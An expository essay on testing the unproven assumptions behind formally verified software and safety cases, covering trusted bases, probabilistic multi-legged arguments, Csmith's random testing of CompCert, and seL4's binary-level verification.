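# Testing what a proof assumes: fuzzing and red-teaming the unproven parts of verified systems and AI safety cases

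## What a proof about software assumes and how a safety case uses it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as a written specification requires. A proof covers every input the specification allows, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Proofs about real software run to thousands of lines, so engineers have a computer check every step. Some write the proof themselves in a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Coq, while others have an automated solver find much of it. Research teams have verified an operating-system kernel (seL4), a C compiler (CompCert) and several storage and distributed systems this way.

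A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The United Kingdom formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and aviation, car making and healthcare followed. Since 2024 it has also drawn wide interest as a way to argue that the most capable AI systems are safe, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written it into their safety frameworks. A safety case that includes a proof depends on the proof's assumptions. Assumption-targeted testing checks those assumptions rather than the proven code.

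### The theorem is conditional

A verification theorem has this form:

a1 and a2 and … and an ⟹ the program meets its specification

Each a is an assumption. If a3 is false on some machine, the implication is still true, but the conclusion no longer follows for that machine. The program may still work, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it to. Engineers use the term trusted base (in full, trusted computing base) for everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) states the guarantee in this conditional form.

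Two kinds of assumption look the same in the formula. Some are formal hypotheses of the theorem, such as that the network may lose messages but never alters them, and anyone who can read the notation can look them up. Others are not stated in the theorem and can go entirely unnoticed, such as that the proof checker works or that the file running in production was built from the source code the team verified.

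seL4, a small operating-system kernel with one of the best-known proofs in the field, relies on an assumption about memory that is only partly proved. *What the Proofs Assume*, a plain-language list of the kernel's assumptions, explains that the model takes memory to behave in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers justify this by proving certain conditions on the kernel, but the machine-checked proof does not guarantee that the list of conditions is complete, so readers have to trust the developers' judgement on that point.

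### The trusted base of a key-value store

A key-value store is a very simple database in which "put" saves a value under a key and "get" returns it. Suppose a team has proven that every get in its store returns the latest value put under that key, even after a crash. The store receives requests over a network and keeps its data on a disk.

*Grove* (Sharma, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, vKV, which runs on several servers at once. vKV, its supporting components and some applications built on it total 2,605 lines of code. The team verified 2,435 of these lines, which took 28,077 lines of specification and proof. The other 170 lines, a 120-line network library and a 50-line filesystem library, are trusted. That count excludes the prover, the compiler, the operating system and the machine.

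Anyone relying on a proof must first trust the specification, which formally states what the system must do and what it may assume. It may require less than users expect. Suppose a client puts 1 under a key, gets no reply because the network lost it, and sends the request again. Meanwhile, another client has put 2 under the same key. If the specification does not require that a repeated request take effect only once, a store that lets the late duplicate overwrite the 2 will pass verification. A specification may also leave out speed. The vKV proof covers only safety properties, meaning that the store never returns a wrong result, so a store that never answers would satisfy them. The seL4 team also concedes that users of its kernel may expect behaviour that the proven properties do not capture.

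Careful reading gives some protection against errors in a short specification, such as the 49-line top-level one for vKV. Lower-level specifications are harder to check this way. In *How can you trust formally verified software?*, a 2017 talk from the chip designer Arm, Reid pointed out that a program depends on a stack of specifications, from the application's own through the operating-system interface and the C standard to the processor architecture. Arm's specification for one processor family ran to 43,000 lines, far too many to be obviously correct.

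The next unproven part is the shim, the code that connects proven code to the operating system, network, disk or users. Our store's shim might read each incoming request with a single system call and pass the result on. But the network protocol TCP delivers a stream of bytes, so one call can return half a request, which the proven code then fails to parse. The shim might also delete its old snapshot of the data before the new one is safely on disk. A power cut between those two steps would lose everything, even if the recovery logic is proven correct. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs across three real verified systems, including both of these faults in one system.

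The environment model is the formal description of how a proof assumes the world outside the proven code behaves. Unlike the shim, it never runs, and it can be wrong even when every line of code does what its author intended. In the vKV model, the network may drop, reorder or duplicate packets. If the team had left out duplication, the theorem would have held only for networks that never duplicate packets, which are not the networks its users have. *PoWER Never Corrupts* (LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues, 2025) models storage for CapybaraKV, another verified key-value store, as a row of chunks, each of which the device writes completely or not at all. A chunk is 8 bytes for the persistent memory that CapybaraKV targets, and typically 512 bytes or 4 kilobytes for a hard drive. After a crash, any subset of the chunks with unfinished writes may have reached the device. If a device could stop halfway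 through a chunk, the model would be wrong, and the store might recover from a crash into a state that the proof had ruled out.

The toolchain consists of the provers, solvers, compilers and build scripts that check the proof and turn the source into a running program. A compiler can mistranslate proven source code, and a prover can have a soundness bug, which makes it accept something false. An interrupt might also kill the solver during a build, and if the build script treats the lack of output as success, the team ships a store that nobody has proven. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* describe a similar failure, in which a verifier reported no error after a signal had killed its solver.

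The lowest-level assumptions are about hardware. The seL4 developers assume that the machine works as their formal model predicts, is run within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with. They also trust about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They list separately the devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, because the proof has to assume that these are absent or do not misbehave. In our example, the network card could be such a device, and a faulty driver could make it write an incoming packet over the table of keys. The disk might also report that data is safe while the data is still in a cache that is lost when the power fails.

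The seL4 developers argue that such a list replaces the review of many thousands of lines of code with the review of a few small, specific items. They advise anyone who worries about the proof to focus on those items, since trouble is much more likely there than in the prover. This argument is persuasive to the extent that the list is complete, and the developers do not claim that a machine has checked its completeness for the memory conditions above.

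### Where a proof sits in a safety case

A safety case starts with a main claim, which its authors break down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a common notation made up of claims, the arguments that link them, and evidence. It adds side-claims, which state what must also be true for a step of the argument to hold.

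For the store, the main claim might be that it will not lose or corrupt a customer's records in a particular data centre. The proof is evidence only for the implication. The assumptions a1 to an are side-claims, and each needs its own evidence from that data centre, with its disks and network cards. Gathering this evidence is easy to skip because a machine-checked proof looks finished.

A leg is one line of argument that could support a claim without the others. The proof, together with the evidence for its assumptions, would be one leg. A long series of test runs in which the software lost no records could be another. A second leg adds support only to the extent that it can fail separately from the first. If the testers took their idea of a correct answer from the same faulty specification that the proof uses, both legs fail together.

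A defeater is a stated reason for doubting a claim, or a step, in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log in which the store returned an outdated value. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a proof step that somebody marked as accepted without proving it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence, even if the evidence itself is sound, such as "The proof is fine, but these disks do not behave like the model." Most doubts about the trusted base are undercutting, so checking the proof again does not answer them.

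Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of an AI safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. They treated the components as independent, and they note that several diverse sub-arguments for one claim might lower that requirement. A proof's assumptions combine in the same way, since one false assumption is enough to void the proof's guarantee.

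A proof's assumptions can also become false over time. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for arguing that a finished system is safe to release, when established practice in safety engineering is to maintain the case from early development until the system is retired. A case that relies on a proof needs this maintenance even if nobody changes the code, because the data centre could make an assumption false by replacing the store's disks with another model.

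### Ways of testing

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. The inputs can come from the operating system as well as from a user. Fonseca and colleagues built a fuzzer that sits between a verified system and its operating system. It duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors, all of which a real operating system is allowed to do.

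Every test needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the observed behaviour is right. A crash is the easiest oracle to use, but it misses a data store that returns the wrong value without crashing. To catch that, the tester could keep a second copy of the data in a plain table and compare every answer with it.

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two implementations, or to a model and an implementation, and examines every disagreement. The tester does not need to know the right answer in advance. For example, a tester could send the same writes to the disk model and to a real disk, cut the power, and look for a result on the real disk that the model does not permit.

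In mutation testing, the tester plants small faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. Negative testing, as Fonseca and colleagues call it, applies the same method to a verified program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If the store still verifies with its duplicate filter switched off, the specification is too weak.

Red-teaming is less mechanical than fuzzing. People, or nowadays AI agents, act as adversaries and look for any way to make the system fail, including ways that violate assumptions nobody listed. They can also attack an argument, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that red-teamers from outside the AI company search the safety case itself for defeaters.

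### Prove it, test it or monitor it

Once a team has written an assumption down, it can do three things about it besides accepting it.

A team can remove an assumption from the list by proving it. The seL4 team used to assume that the compiler and linker were correct, but it no longer has to on the processor architectures where it verifies the compiled binary against the source. This verification introduces a new, smaller dependency, because it relies partly on two automated solvers that the developers rate below their main proof assistant. The developers also say that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and people have to validate those by other means.

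Testers can check an assumption before the system goes into service. Tests take much less work than proofs, and they work on things that have no formal description, such as a particular disk. They can show that an assumption is false, but not that it holds in every case. When tests find no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried and how well their oracle detects failures.

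Developers can also have the system monitor an assumption while it runs and act if the assumption fails. The CapybaraKV store keeps a checksum, a short number computed from the data, and verifies it before using what it reads back. Its developers therefore need not assume that the device returns what they wrote. They make the weaker assumption that no more than a fixed number of bits on the device have gone bad. For their checksum, that number is one if the data can be any length. They also proved that the check works. For drivers whose hardware access could halt the system, the seL4 developers similarly suggest wrapping the driver in a small verified component that validates each access. A monitor is useful only where a failure is detectable and the system can respond safely. A store can refuse to answer, but some other systems have no safe response.

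Effort is limited, and a formula that Barrett and colleagues take from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and questioning safety cases, helps to show what is at stake in spending it. Let C be the claim that the store returns correct values in service, E1 the proof, and E2 a test campaign that finds nothing wrong. Then

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which the tests raise confidence in the claim. The numerator on the right cannot exceed 1, so the factor cannot exceed 1 / P(E2 | E1). Suppose the testers exercise only the proven code, under conditions that satisfy every assumption. Given the proof, a clean result was nearly certain beforehand, say 99%, so it can raise confidence by at most about 1% of its former value. If they instead test an assumption that an informed engineer would have given a 70% chance of surviving, a clean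 result can raise confidence by up to 43% of its former value, and a failure exposes a fault that the proof could never have shown. These percentages are invented, but the limit is always higher when a clean result is less certain beforehand. The formula does not determine which assumption to address, or whether to prove, test or monitor it.

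## Combining a proof with tests in one argument, 1979 to 2012

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates the first proof of a program to 1948, when Alan Turing proved a small program correct. Computer scientists have disagreed in print since the 1970s about how much such a proof is worth, and safety engineers later tried to answer the question with probabilities.

### The dispute over program proof

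In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification would never play the role in computing that proof plays in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and build on it, and De Millo and colleagues did not expect program proofs to go through that social process. They also objected that software lacks continuity, since one wrong character can change everything a program does, whereas a small change to a bridge usually has a small effect. They added that real programs keep changing and have complex specifications. An earlier version of the paper opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser about how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches a person's vague, intuitive idea of it.

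Some readers welcomed this. Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year that the paper had explained to him why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. A later commentary on another reply, also titled *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with excellent observations but criticises it for framing the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though the commentary concedes that there were quite a few such supporters.

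Machine checking has since weakened the objection about social processes, because a computer now checks the steps that no colleague would read. It does not help with Rosser's question, because people still have to judge whether the specification is right.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more fundamental objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which he described as a causal model of that structure. He held that deduction can establish facts about the algorithm but not what a physical machine will do when it runs the program. He concluded that program verification, as a general and completely reliable guarantee of performance, is "not even a theoretical possibility". For the key-value store, only observation can show whether a particular processor and disk behave like the model.

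The article provoked angry replies. The letter *Editorial Process Verification* accuses Fetzer of misrepresenting the field by claiming that its purpose is to give an absolute guarantee of correctness. In a later online exchange, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

The best answer to Fetzer accepts that a program proof is about a model of the machine. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about a model, and the calculation is useful because somebody has measured the strength of the steel. Tests on the real machine can likewise provide evidence for a proof's assumptions. Fetzer is right that this never produces certainty about the machine. But his objection applies equally to a proof whose assumptions are almost certainly true and one whose assumptions are doubtful, so it doesn't help us judge how much confidence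 either deserves.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose that a proof is valid and its assumptions are a1 to an. The claim can then be false only if at least one assumption is false, which gives

P(claim false) ≤ P(at least one ai false) ≤ P(a1 false) + P(a2 false) + … + P(an false)

The last step works because the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) derive the same limit for a proof with its assumptions taken together. The sum follows when an assessor lists the assumptions separately. The probabilities are an assessor's degrees of belief.

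For the store, an assessor might give a probability of 0.05 that the disks do not behave like the model, 0.02 that the specification is wrong and 0.001 that the prover has accepted something false. These invented values add up to 0.071, so the assessor can be at least 92.9% confident in the claim. If the three doubts were independent, the probability that at least one assumption is false would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.999, or about 0.070, which is only slightly less than the sum.

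Making the same proof more elegant or detailed cannot lower the total of 0.071, because the proof already makes the claim certain if the assumptions hold. Checking it with a different prover tests the third assumption, but even removing that assumption's entire 0.001 would leave 0.070. Halving the doubt about the disks would lower the total to 0.046. A new proof helps only if it establishes something the team previously assumed, as when the seL4 developers verified their compiled binary.

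The sum can be too pessimistic, because a store may keep working even when an assumption is false. If the assessor thinks a mismatch between disk and model has a one in five chance of making the claim false, the disk term falls to 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 and the total to 0.031.

A more serious difficulty is obtaining the numbers. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue that a proper risk assessment needs a numerical confidence in its claims. But Bloomfield and Littlewood say that assigning values to the many parameters in such formulas is a "huge difficulty". The sum is therefore more reliable for showing which doubts are largest than for measuring the total.

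### Adding a leg of tests

A safety case can also support its claim with a second line of argument, called a leg. A British defence standard for safety-critical software, Def Stan 00-55, suggested one leg based on logical proof and another on statistical testing. Engineers had used such arguments for years without a theory of how much confidence the second leg adds. In 2003, Bloomfield and Littlewood first presented what they called a tentative beginning to such a theory.

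They distinguish two weaknesses in a leg: its assumptions may be false, or its evidence may be too thin. Their example is a protection system, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Each occasion on which it has to act is a demand, and the claim is that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If it handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, an assessor can be 99% confident in the claim, provided that the tests represent real operation and are independent of one another. The remaining 1% of doubt, which Bloomfield and Littlewood call α, exists because the test run was finite. If p is the probability that the leg's assumptions are false, then

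P(claim false, given the tests) ≤ α(1 − p) + p

With α and p both at 0.01, the limit on the total doubt is about 0.02, so a 1% doubt about the assumptions (p) doubles it. More tests would reduce α, but the total doubt cannot fall below p. For a valid proof, α is zero, so all of the doubt comes from p.

Now let the same claim rest on both a proof and tests. Write p for the probability that the proof's assumptions are false, and r for the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false. The claim is true if the proof's assumptions hold. If only the proof's assumptions fail, the tests still count and leave a doubt of α. If both sets fail, Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false. This gives

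P(claim false, given both legs) ≤ α(p − r) + r

In their example, α is 0.1 and each leg's assumptions have a 0.1 chance of being false. The tests alone justify 81% confidence and the proof alone 90%. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, r is 0.01 and confidence rises to 98.1%. If r is 0.05, confidence is 94.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, r is 0.1 and confidence stays at 90%, so the tests add nothing to the proof.

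Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence is realistic. An assessor who finds that the tests did not represent real use has reason to wonder whether the developers also misunderstood what the specification should require. Using different people does not necessarily solve this. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that physicists worldwide checked one another's work but were still overconfident, for more than a century, about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light. That finding also counts against relying too heavily on the social processes that De Millo and colleagues admired.

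Suppose the store's testers run it on the real disks but take their oracle from the specification that the proof uses. The two legs then share an assumption, and both fail if the specification is wrong, so r is 0.02. If α is 0.1 and the tests have no other weakness, the limit is 0.1 × (0.071 − 0.02) + 0.02, or about 0.025. An assessor who wrongly treated the legs as independent might multiply their separate doubts, 0.071 for the proof and 0.118 for the tests, and get 0.008, about a third of 0.025. Running the tests for longer could only lower the limit towards 0.02. To get below 0.02, the team would need a different oracle, perhaps one that customers wrote without seeing the specification.

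Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest deliberately choosing the two sets of assumptions so that they are unlikely to fail together. They expect this to have a drawback, since each leg would probably have to rely on weaker assumptions and so need more evidence.

If testing reveals a kind of fault that the proof was supposed to rule out, confidence in the proof leg drops to zero. The testing leg may still hold, because it doesn't require the system to be free of faults. One failure and 6,635 failure-free demands would still support the claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence.

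### When good news lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied the dependence between a proof and tests in more detail. They built a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by conditional probabilities. The main ones are how often the system actually fails, whether the specification is correct, whether the test oracle is correct, and the results of verification and testing. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that any system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

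In many cases the second leg helped as expected. With one set of starting beliefs, verification alone and testing alone each left a 12% doubt that the system met the target of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, and together they left 4.5%. But the result depended heavily on the link between specification and oracle. In another example, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong, the system had passed verification, and 4,602 tests had found no failure. With this same evidence, the remaining doubt was 0.022% if the oracle was sure to be right whenever the specification was wrong, and 9.8% if it was sure to be wrong then.

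Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a successful verification weakened the overall argument. The table gives the confidence in the claim and the chance, derived from the probabilities they list, that the specification is wrong.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
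| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Each piece of evidence raises confidence by itself, but adding the verification to the tests lowers it from 99.96% to 96.7% because of the assessor's starting beliefs. The assessor thought that the system had less than a 1% chance of being free of failures even if the specification was correct, and that an imperfect system would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. A pass was therefore very unlikely if the specification was correct but certain if it was wrong, so passing made a wrong specification much more likely than before. The assessor also believed that a wrong specification would usually come with a wrong oracle, in which case 10,006 tests without a failure would prove nothing.

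In their explanation, Littlewood and Wright emphasise that the clean tests make the assessor more suspicious of the oracle and, through it, of the specification. But in their figures the tests raise the chance of a wrong oracle only from 0.033% to 0.043%, while the successful verification makes a wrong specification about a hundred times more likely.

Tests can have a similar effect even without a proof. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the chance that the oracle was wrong rose from 0.6% to 47%.

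This result does not show that teams should avoid favourable evidence. Littlewood and Wright warn that some of these starting beliefs may be unrealistic and that their pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They show that it could happen, but leave open whether it would when real experts judge real systems. They also looked for the reverse case, in which clean tests weaken a proof that had raised confidence, but found none and conjecture that it is impossible in their model. Clean tests can still add almost nothing to a proof. In one example, 19,921 clean tests raised confidence from 67.018% with verification alone to 67.025%. The assessor had started with a 43% belief that the specification and the oracle were both wrong.

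Each probability in the sum of doubts must therefore be the one the assessor holds after the proof has succeeded. If a team gave its specification a 2% chance of being wrong, and a program it expected to be faulty then passed verification at the first attempt, the team should reread the specification before using the 2% again.

### A channel that may be perfect

The examples so far combine two arguments about one system. Engineers can also build a system with two channels, each of which can bring it to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby took their inspiration for *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so somebody might plausibly have claimed that its design had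 no faults.

An assessor cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels to get the probability that both fail, because some demands are harder than others. If one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Experiments with separately written programs have confirmed that such failures are not independent.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simpler channel, B. Instead of the probability that it fails on a particular demand, they use the probability pB that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The complex channel, A, fails on a random demand with probability pA. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

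P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given B is imperfect) × pB = pA × pB

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The final step holds because B's imperfection is a fixed fact about the whole channel, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand. The result also requires that B never fails if it is perfect, and that pA and pB are the true chances, not estimates. If A fails on 0.001 of demands and B has a 0.01 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 0.00001 of demands.

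Littlewood and Rushby point out that a valid proof of B does not guarantee that B is perfect, because the specification may be flawed. They treat the proof as evidence for a low pB and consider values from 0.01 down to 0.0001 credible. The value of pB must therefore still account for doubts about the tools and about how much the verification covered.

In practice, assessors have only beliefs about pA and pB, and those beliefs may depend on each other. If A fails in a test, the assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood the safety requirements, which B shares. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability q that a common fault defeats both channels, and assume that the system then always fails. The limit becomes

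P(system fails) ≤ q + (1 − q) × pA × pB

With q at 0.00001 and the earlier values for the channels, this comes to about 0.00002, half of it from common faults. If the developers improved both channels until pA and pB were 0.0001, the product would fall to 0.00000001, but the total would stay just above 0.00001. A better proof of B would make almost no difference, for the same reason that more work on the store's proof could not lower the 0.071.

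Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that Q is hard to estimate, and they describe an alternative that does not need it, from Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013). If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. The assessor can then be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below the product, 0.00000001, however the two doubts depend on each other.

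Two aircraft incidents show what the product does not cover. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The aircraft had two computers to control the fuel pumps. The one the system rated healthier produced correct commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute both problems to the same mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy computer, and regard the incident as essentially a common-cause failure.

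In the other incident, in May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, but the monitor raised an alarm and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had done what its designers specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded.

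## Testing a verified compiler and attacking a verified kernel, 2009 to 2018

Assessors could only guess at such probabilities until developers verified two pieces of software of a realistic size, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 kernel. The seL4 developers published their proof in 2009. Outsiders then tried to break both systems. Researchers at the University of Utah fed random programs to CompCert, and professional hackers attacked a helicopter that ran seL4.

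### How Csmith finds compiler bugs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They used differential testing, in which a script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the resulting executables and compares their outputs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its non-pointer global variables. If one compiler's executable prints a different checksum from the majority, that compiler is probably wrong.

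Voting works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for their type. If a program does one of these things, the compiler may do anything. In another 52 cases the standard lets the compiler choose, for example the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. Two correct compilers could give different results for a program that depends on either, causing a false alarm.

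Csmith therefore builds each program piece by piece, choosing randomly from a grammar for part of C, and discards any piece it cannot show to be safe. It puts arithmetic inside small functions that check for overflow, and it keeps array indexes within bounds. It also tracks where each pointer may point and which variables each expression may read or change. If it has generated `p + func()` and finds that `func` may change `p`, the sum could depend on which side the compiler evaluates first, so Csmith drops the call and tries something else.

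Loops need an extra check because a later line can make an earlier one unsafe. If the first line of a loop dereferences a pointer and the last line sets that pointer to null, the second pass through the loop dereferences a null pointer. When Csmith finishes generating a loop, it repeats its analysis and deletes code from the end of the loop until the program is safe again.

Voting cannot detect a mistake that all the compilers make. But Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which is a better result than the experiments with separately written programs would suggest. They think this is because most compiler bugs are in the optimising stages, which work on an internal form of the program that differs greatly between compilers.

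Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers: five open-source ones, five commercial ones and CompCert. They reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two that received most of the testing. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The commercial compilers each did both within a few hours. They estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries.

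### The bugs in CompCert

CompCert's theorem covers any program that compiles successfully and does not run into undefined behaviour. For such a program, the assembly code that CompCert produces behaves as the source code does. The first silent error that Csmith exposed came from a function that returns the value of this comparison:

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0 because it did not treat the comparison as signed. This bug and five like it were in the compiler's unproven front end, which converts the source text into the form where the proof began, so the proven stages received an incorrect version of the program and translated it correctly.

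Two further bugs made CompCert generate an instruction with −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold anything below −32,768. The fault was in CompCert's formal model of PowerPC assembly language, which set no limit on this number, so the proof allowed the instruction. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the separate program that turns assembly code into machine code, would catch such values. It did, so the user would have seen an error message instead of getting a wrong program.

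The number of CompCert bugs attributed to Csmith depends on which failures one counts. Six bugs silently produced wrong code, and the assembler caught two more, for a total of eight. Yang and colleagues also mention "a handful" of crashes, so a count of every kind of failure would be higher.

Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types. Csmith then found no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011, although the testers used about six years of processor time on CompCert. It was the only compiler tested in which they found no bugs in the middle end, the stages that optimise the program.

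This is good evidence that CompCert's proven optimisations are correct, because Csmith was designed mainly to test the middle end and ten unproven compilers failed the same kind of test. CompCert is also smaller than GCC, but simplicity alone is not enough to prevent bugs. TCC, a simple compiler that does very little optimisation, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM.

A better reply is that testing can also make an unproven compiler pass nearly all of these tests. In an experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 1.9 gave wrong results for about 2,000 of them and LLVM 2.8 for about two. Some versions in between did much worse, and LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found. CompCert's clean result also covers only the features that Csmith could generate. At the time, these did not include floating-point numbers, strings, dynamic memory, recursion or function pointers.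 (Researchers later used Csmith on Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, as well.)

Yang and colleagues concluded that verification complements testing but does not replace it. They added that nobody yet seemed to understand in detail which tests a proof like CompCert's makes unnecessary.

### What CompCert still trusts

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), Monniaux and Boulmé went through CompCert stage by stage to find where errors could still enter. They also examined the bugs that users and developers had found in CompCert and two research versions of it.

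At the front of CompCert, the stages that prepare the source text and split it into symbols are unproven. The parser, which works out the program's structure, now has a proof, but it relies on an unproven stage to distinguish type names from other names. Another unproven stage then simplifies the result and adds types. One bug there made the compiler reserve three bytes for an array that needed four, because it measured a global variable instead of a local one with the same name.

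At the other end, the proven part of the compiler stops at a data structure that describes the instructions, before any assembly text is written. Unproven code then expands some compound instructions into several real ones and prints everything as text, which another toolchain, such as GCC's, assembles and links. Most of the later bugs were in the expanding and printing. CompCert printed the numbers for one rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. A research version for Kalray processors printed "nand" as "and", which its developers discovered by compiling random programs. A mistake in the code for copying memory made CompCert silently produce wrong programs on four processor architectures.

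Some false assumptions had not yet caused any harm. CompCert's model of assembly language lists the registers (small stores inside the processor) that each compound instruction overwrites. Monniaux and Boulmé report that several of these lists were incomplete on three architectures. None of the omissions seems to have produced wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But on two of the architectures, a developer could have added a standard optimisation, proven it correct, and made the compiler produce wrong programs. Passing earlier tests would not have prevented this, because those tests would have run on a version without the optimisation.

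Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the proven parts of CompCert. They also knew of none caused by the Coq proof assistant or by the tool that translates CompCert's Coq code into OCaml, even though Coq averaged one critical bug a year. They consider it very unlikely that someone would accidentally trigger a prover bug, believe a false theorem as a result, and notice nothing odd in the code or the tests.

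Based on this record, they would give priority to checking CompCert's model of assembly language, and its conventions for calling other code, against the real machines. They say that academics often concentrate on removing the need to trust the OCaml translation and certain logical axioms, which may not be the most urgent task. They recommend ordinary systematic testing of every case to catch the printing errors.

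A record of known bugs partly reflects where people looked. The random tests have less of this problem because they run the whole compiler, from source text to result, and would reveal wrong code whichever stage caused it. But they can easily miss a fault that only a very unusual program triggers. Monniaux and Boulmé themselves also warn against drawing general conclusions from a single project.

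### Removing the compiler from seL4's assumptions

The seL4 team also had to consider the compiler, which their original article, *seL4*, assumed was correct. They could have compiled the kernel with CompCert, but Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, explaining that this would have left a gap. CompCert's proof uses a different logic, and the seL4 team could not be certain that both proofs made the same assumptions about what C code means.

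The team instead checked the output of an ordinary compiler. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) proved that the binary produced by GCC 4.5.1 does only what the verified C code allows. A decompiler uses a formal model of the Arm instruction set to translate the binary into logic. A purpose-built prover, helped by several automated solvers, then compares the C and binary versions of each function in a common graph language. The comparison should fail if GCC mistranslates a function or the linker joins the compiled pieces incorrectly.

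The work extended the proof from 9,500 lines of C to the binary. It succeeded for every verified function at a moderate level of optimisation and, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, for many functions at a higher level. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) acknowledges that relying on highly optimised solvers raises a question of correctness, and describes an attempt to repeat the check with more dependable tools. In 2021 the team extended the binary proof to 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021).

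Sewell and colleagues left out the assembly routines and the instructions that control hardware directly. The assumptions about assembly code, start-up code, hardware and devices remain, as does one about the processor's cache and translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The cache holds copies of recently used memory, and the TLB records which physical memory each program's addresses refer to. The seL4 developers assume that managing them does not affect the kernel's behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. If the kernel takes a page of memory from one program and gives it to another without clearing the old TLB entry, the first program may still be able to read the page, even though the proven C code has updated its own records correctly.

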